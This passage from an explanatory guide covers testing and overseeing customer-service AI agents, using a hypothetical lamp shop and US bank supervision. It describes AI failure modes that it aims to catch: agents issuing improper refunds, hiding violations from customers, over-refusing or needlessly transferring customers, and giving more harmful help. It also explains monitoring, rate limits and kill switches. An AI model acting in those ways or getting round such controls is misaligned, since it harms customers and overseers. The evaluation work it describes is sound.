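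The failure needs both the summaries and the notes field. Forbidden requests jump when the shop adds the summaries, but they also fall to 4 when it takes the notes field out of the complete agent and keeps the summaries. Perhaps a customer once claimed in a chat that someone had promised a full refund, and an employee's note about another item reads "full refund approved". The model doesn't act on either text alone, but it does when they seem to agree. If the shop had added the summaries before the notes, the jump would have come with the notes, and the shop would have blamed them instead.

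The size of this interaction is

*f*(both) − *f*(notes only) − *f*(summaries only) + *f*(neither) = 19 − 4 − 4 + 3 = 14

Three forbidden requests occur without either text, and 16 more occur with both. Each text alone adds one, and the other 14 appear only when both are present.

Testing only by removing parts can also mislead. If the note and the summary both contained the same false approval, and either was enough to convince the model, removing one would change nothing, and the shop might conclude that neither was at fault. Adding each without the other would show that either can cause the failure on its own. Five optional parts allow 2⁵ = 32 configurations, but adding the parts in one order and then removing each from the complete agent requires testing only ten.

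Removing a part often changes something else. Without the summaries, the model's input is also shorter, which could itself help the model follow the rules. The shop can test this by replacing the summaries with equally long ones about unrelated matters. The shop should also call `issue_refund` directly with an amount of 180. If the function issues the refund, it needs to be fixed, regardless of why the model requested it.

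Lee and colleagues, who could not tell which part of their research agents weakened refusals, call for experiments of this kind.

### Comparing two versions on the same cases

A difference between 2 and 3 failures in 100 cases could easily be chance, while 4 and 19 clearly differ. For results in between, the shop needs a statistical test. Suppose it rewrites the system prompt and runs 300 cases with both versions:

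| | New prompt passes | New prompt fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Old prompt passes** | 259 | 21 |
| **Old prompt fails** | 8 | 12 |

Failures rise from 20 to 33. The 271 cases with the same result under both prompts give no indication of which prompt is better. If the prompts were equally good, each of the other 29 cases would be as likely to fail only with the old prompt as only with the new one, like a coin toss. The exact McNemar test calculates how often 29 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 21 to 8:

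*p* = 2 × [C(29, 0) + C(29, 1) + … + C(29, 8)] / 2²⁹ ≈ 0.024

A split this uneven would occur by chance about 2.4% of the time, which is fairly good evidence that the new prompt fails more often. The estimated increase is 4.3 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 0.9 to 7.8.

An unpaired test comparing 20 failures in 300 with 33 in 300 would give a *p* of about 0.06. It is weaker because some cases are much harder than others, and pairing removes that variation. The gap between paired and unpaired results can be larger in practice. In Huyut's bank, violations rose from 60 to 69 of 624 runs when the agent had a long memory. Eleven pairs of runs had a violation only with the memory and two only without it, which gives the reported *p* of 0.02. An unpaired test of the same totals would give about 0.40.

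The test assumes that the pairs are independent, but Huyut's 624 pairs come from 39 situations, each in four versions and run on four models. One difficult situation could therefore produce several failures, so the evidence is probably somewhat weaker than 0.02 suggests. The shop would have the same problem if its 300 cases were 30 situations with ten wordings each.

A large *p* doesn't prove that two versions are equally safe. If six cases fail only with the new prompt and two only with the old, *p* is 0.29, although the split is three to one. Trying many versions can also produce false positives. Among 20 new prompts that are no better than the old one, about one would reach *p* < 0.05 by chance, so the shop should retest the version it prefers on new cases.

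The shop should also read the 21 new failures before rejecting the prompt. If they are all unnecessary escalations, and the 8 fixed cases were improper refunds, the shop may prefer the new prompt even though it fails more often.

### What zero failures can rule out

Suppose the agent makes no improper refund in 300 independent runs. Its true failure rate could still be above zero. If the rate is *q*, the chance of 300 runs without a failure is (1 − *q*)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when

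(1 − *q*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *q* ≈ 0.01

The shop can therefore rule out failure rates above about 1% with 95% confidence, but not lower ones. At 1%, an agent that handles 100,000 conversations would fail in about 1,000 of them. When *n* runs produce no failures and *n* is large, the limit is roughly 3/*n*. To rule out a failure rate above 1 in 10,000, the shop would need about 30,000 clean runs.

The calculation also assumes that the test cases resemble the conversations the agent will have. Running Dana's case 300 times would measure only how reliably the agent handles that case. A random sample also includes few rare requests. If 1% of customers ask to change the card on their account, a random sample of 300 conversations contains about three such requests, and three successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 63%. The shop should therefore test its riskiest requests separately, with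 more tests for those where a failure could do more damage. The limit also doesn't apply to attackers, who look for wording that makes the agent fail.

Rules enforced in code take far fewer runs to test. To test the $100 limit in `issue_refund`, an engineer can request $100, then $100.01, then two $90 refunds at the same moment. The function applies the same check to every customer, so a few calls near the limit reveal more about it than hundreds of conversations would.

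### Changes that call for a new test

Nubank's work on its Card Management agent shows why even well-meant edits need testing. The team twice revised an agent's prompt and tool-use rules by hand. In simulation, Alcobaça and colleagues found that unnecessary transfers to employees rose from 22.4% to 34.0% after one revision and from 28.8% to 34.0% after the other. The simulations also revealed that a server set-up lacked the software to read the model's tool calls.

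Lee and colleagues recommend repeating safety tests whenever the model, its instructions, its tools or the orchestration logic change. A customer service agent also depends on documents, which employees may edit without thinking of it as a change to the agent. The shop could use a list like this:

| Change | What to run again |
|---|---|
| Model version | Every case, several times each, including attacks and harmless requests |
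| System prompt, or the code that assembles it | Cases for the edited rule, cases where several rules apply at once, and a sample of all the others |
| Tool description or code | Direct calls to the tool, then every case that uses it or a similar tool |
| Policy documents | Searches that should find the changed page, questions whose answer has changed, and questions whose answer should be the same |
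| Routing or handoffs | Cases on the border between two specialists, requests with conditions, and complete runs through each changed route |

A new model needs the full set of tests because it can change any decision the agent makes. It may answer ordinary questions better but no longer refuse harmful ones. In a comparison by Lee and colleagues, GPT-5.2 answered 62% of 50 difficult science questions correctly on its own and 70% inside the agent Biomni, but its rate of harmful help on direct requests rose from 2% to 24%.

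The model or the software around it can also change without the shop doing anything. The shop can limit such changes by requesting a fixed model version, where its provider offers one, and can detect them by running a small set of test cases every day. Each trace should record the exact configuration, so employees can later find the conversations a faulty version handled. If the shop changes its simulated customer or its grading model, it also needs to rerun the old agent, because the old scores are no longer comparable with new ones.

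Reading the failures and keeping the simulated tools consistent with the real ones take more work than running the simulations. At Nubank, 100 simulated conversations took less than ten minutes on average, so computing time is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Alcobaça and colleagues report that most of their engineering effort went into integration.

### Releasing a new version in stages

Nubank tested new versions of its agent both in simulation and with customers. The team stated in advance what a new version should improve and how much improvement would qualify it for a live test. In that test, some customers got the new version while others continued with the old one. Running both at once matters because a postal strike in the week of the release could otherwise make the new version look worse than it is.

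The live tests were large enough to measure common outcomes quite precisely. For example, Card Management's share of customers who finished without asking for a human rose by 4.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 4.1 to 5.7. That result used about 27,800 observations, but the satisfaction score used only about 2,000. When the bank later replaced the agent's model, the satisfaction score changed by −1.2 points, with an interval from −4.0 to 1.6, which rules out a large fall but not a small one.

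Rare failures take more conversations to detect. Suppose the lamp shop sends 1,000 customers to a new agent that makes an improper refund in 0.1% of conversations. The chance of at least one improper refund during this stage is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. With 3,000 customers, it is 95%. A first day with a few hundred customers and no improper refunds would provide almost no evidence that the agent is free of this failure.

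The shop can add an earlier stage in which the agent proposes each refund and an employee decides whether to send it. This limits the damage and gives the shop a human decision to compare with each proposal. It may also make the agent look safer than it is, since employees who approve hundreds of correct refunds may stop looking closely. The shop could add a few invented proposals that break the rules to see whether employees reject them.

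### Checking actions as well as conversations

Huyut recommends that banks read the action log because a sample of conversations misses violations that the agent denies to the customer. Software can also use the log to check every payment. If 1% of 10,000 weekly conversations lead to an improper refund, an employee who instead reads 100 random transcripts will find only about one of the 100 cases.

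For each refund, the software can check that the order was late, that it belonged to the logged-in customer, and that its refunds total at most $100. It can also look for messages that mention a refund or ticket without a matching record. These records should come from the payment provider and the staff queue rather than from the agent's own report. The check has to run again after the conversation ends, because a delayed request can still create a second payment.

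Over-refusals are harder to find because they leave no payment to inspect. The shop can search for conversations where a customer with a qualifying order asked for a refund but no payment or ticket followed. Employees still need to read some conversations, because payment records don't show whether the agent frightened someone into buying a warranty.

### Limits that stop the agent

An audit the next morning may come too late. The shop's daily cap stops refunds automatically, but an hourly limit can stop them sooner. Suppose the agent normally averages two refunds an hour, day and night. If refunds occur independently, the chance of eight or more in a given hour is about 0.11%. Blocking the eighth refund in any hour would therefore interrupt normal business about once every 38 days, and it would limit a thief with many stolen accounts to $700 an hour.

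A patient thief could stay below the hourly limit, so the shop still needs the daily cap. A storm that delays 60 deliveries would set off the alarm even if there were no fault or theft. An employee should then be able to check the orders and raise the limit, but the agent should not.

### Handing the conversation to a person

The agent also needs limits within a conversation. For example, the orchestration layer could transfer the customer to an employee after two failed tool calls. That employee needs the trace and the order record, because the agent's summary may repeat the mistake that caused the transfer. The software should also withdraw the agent's refund tool when it transfers the customer, so that the agent and the employee can't both refund Omar.

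A shop's agent can transfer too many customers to employees or too few. Nubank counted unnecessary transfers, which take up staff time and make customers wait. But an agent can reduce transfers by making it hard to reach a person, so the shop should separately count customers who needed an employee and didn't get one.

Transfers help only if enough employees are available to take them. If the agent handles 2,000 conversations a day and transfers 15%, employees receive 300, which is 50 hours of work at ten minutes each. Switching the agent off and sending every customer to an employee would raise that to about 333 hours. A shop staffed for 50 hours would be reluctant to switch the agent off completely, which is a reason to prepare a way to switch off only part of it.

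### Switching it off

The lamp shop could first cancel the credential that lets the agent issue refunds and leave the agent answering questions about bulbs. If the agent is showing people other customers' addresses, the shop would also have to cut off its access to order records. Removing the chat button isn't enough if the same tools can still be reached another way. The shop also has to deal with requests already on their way to the payment provider.

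A fast shutdown helps only after someone has noticed the problem. Meta disabled its assistant on the day it discovered the Instagram takeovers, but the breach had begun 44 days earlier. To rehearse, the shop should plant a harmless fault in a test system and time how long employees take to detect it and stop the agent.

It is unclear how many operators could do this. American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* describes a survey of 230 US banking professionals by Wolters Kluwer, a company that sells compliance software. Asked where their bank was least prepared for AI risks, 34% named procedures for shutting a model down and 38% named reporting AI failures to regulators. The 72% in the headline is the sum of these two figures. But respondents named only their bank's weakest area, so some who chose shutdown may work at banks with a working switch, and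 some who chose reporting may work at banks without one. Neither 72% nor 34% can therefore be taken as the share of banks without a switch.

### What US bank supervisors ask about

In April 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, revised its model risk guidance with the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) says the guidance does not cover generative or agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving".

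The guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to produce quantitative estimates, and it excludes ordinary rule-based software. A refund agent's language model and the code that enforces its $100 limit would therefore both fall outside the guidance. Huyut objects that the guidance leaves out the system that banks deploy. The omission matters less in practice because the guidance isn't enforceable even for the models it covers, and banks must obey consumer law whatever software they use.

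In October, Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) carried a Reuters report that US regulators were asking banks how they limit their agents, how they approve and track the agents' actions, and how they can shut the agents down. Reuters relied on unnamed sources, and the three agencies declined to comment.

On 4 November, OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) announced a framework for the examiners who inspect banks. "Super intelligence" is the US government's new term for AI in general, so the framework also covers ordinary customer service agents. It has 16 components under six headings, which National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* explains roughly as follows:

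| Heading | What examiners consider |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Which actions the system may perform |
| Risk | What happens if an output or action is wrong |
| Control | Safeguards against unauthorised or unsafe actions |
| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who is accountable |
| Resilience | Whether the bank can detect, contain and repair failures while essential services continue |
| Assurance | Whether testing, records and independent review show that the controls still work |

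These questions concern the whole system rather than the model. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) reports that, under the framework, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal text. The framework sorts uses into four tiers by factors such as the consequences of a decision, whether the bank can reverse it, and how independently the system acts. The second-highest tier includes messages that an agent sends to customers on its own initiative. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) says the highest tier covers uses with significant autonomy that could affect customers or money. A bank agent that pays refunds without approval could plausibly belong in that tier.

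Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) reports that validating a system once may not be enough when model updates, prompts or an outside supplier's changes alter its behaviour. For riskier uses, examiners may consider whether the people who oversee an agent have enough information, authority and practical ability to intervene. An employee who sees only the agent's summary, or who can't cancel a payment, would probably not meet that description.

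National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* says banks should consider keeping enough records to reconstruct an agent's significant actions, and setting up procedures to suspend the agent and reverse harm. According to Legal 500, a bank may need to identify every customer affected by a failure, assess the harm to each and have someone independent verify that it has put things right. If a faulty prompt made the agent deny valid refunds for a week, repaying only the customers who complained would leave out those who accepted the denial.

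The framework creates no new requirements, so it can't oblige a bank to run a certain number of tests or stay below a certain failure rate. The OCC doesn't expect banks to use it to assess themselves either. Huyut describes a similar reliance on existing law in the EU, where the AI Act's high-risk category for banking covers creditworthiness and credit scoring but not customer service. A European bank whose agent wrongly refuses to cancel a loan would be held responsible under consumer credit law.
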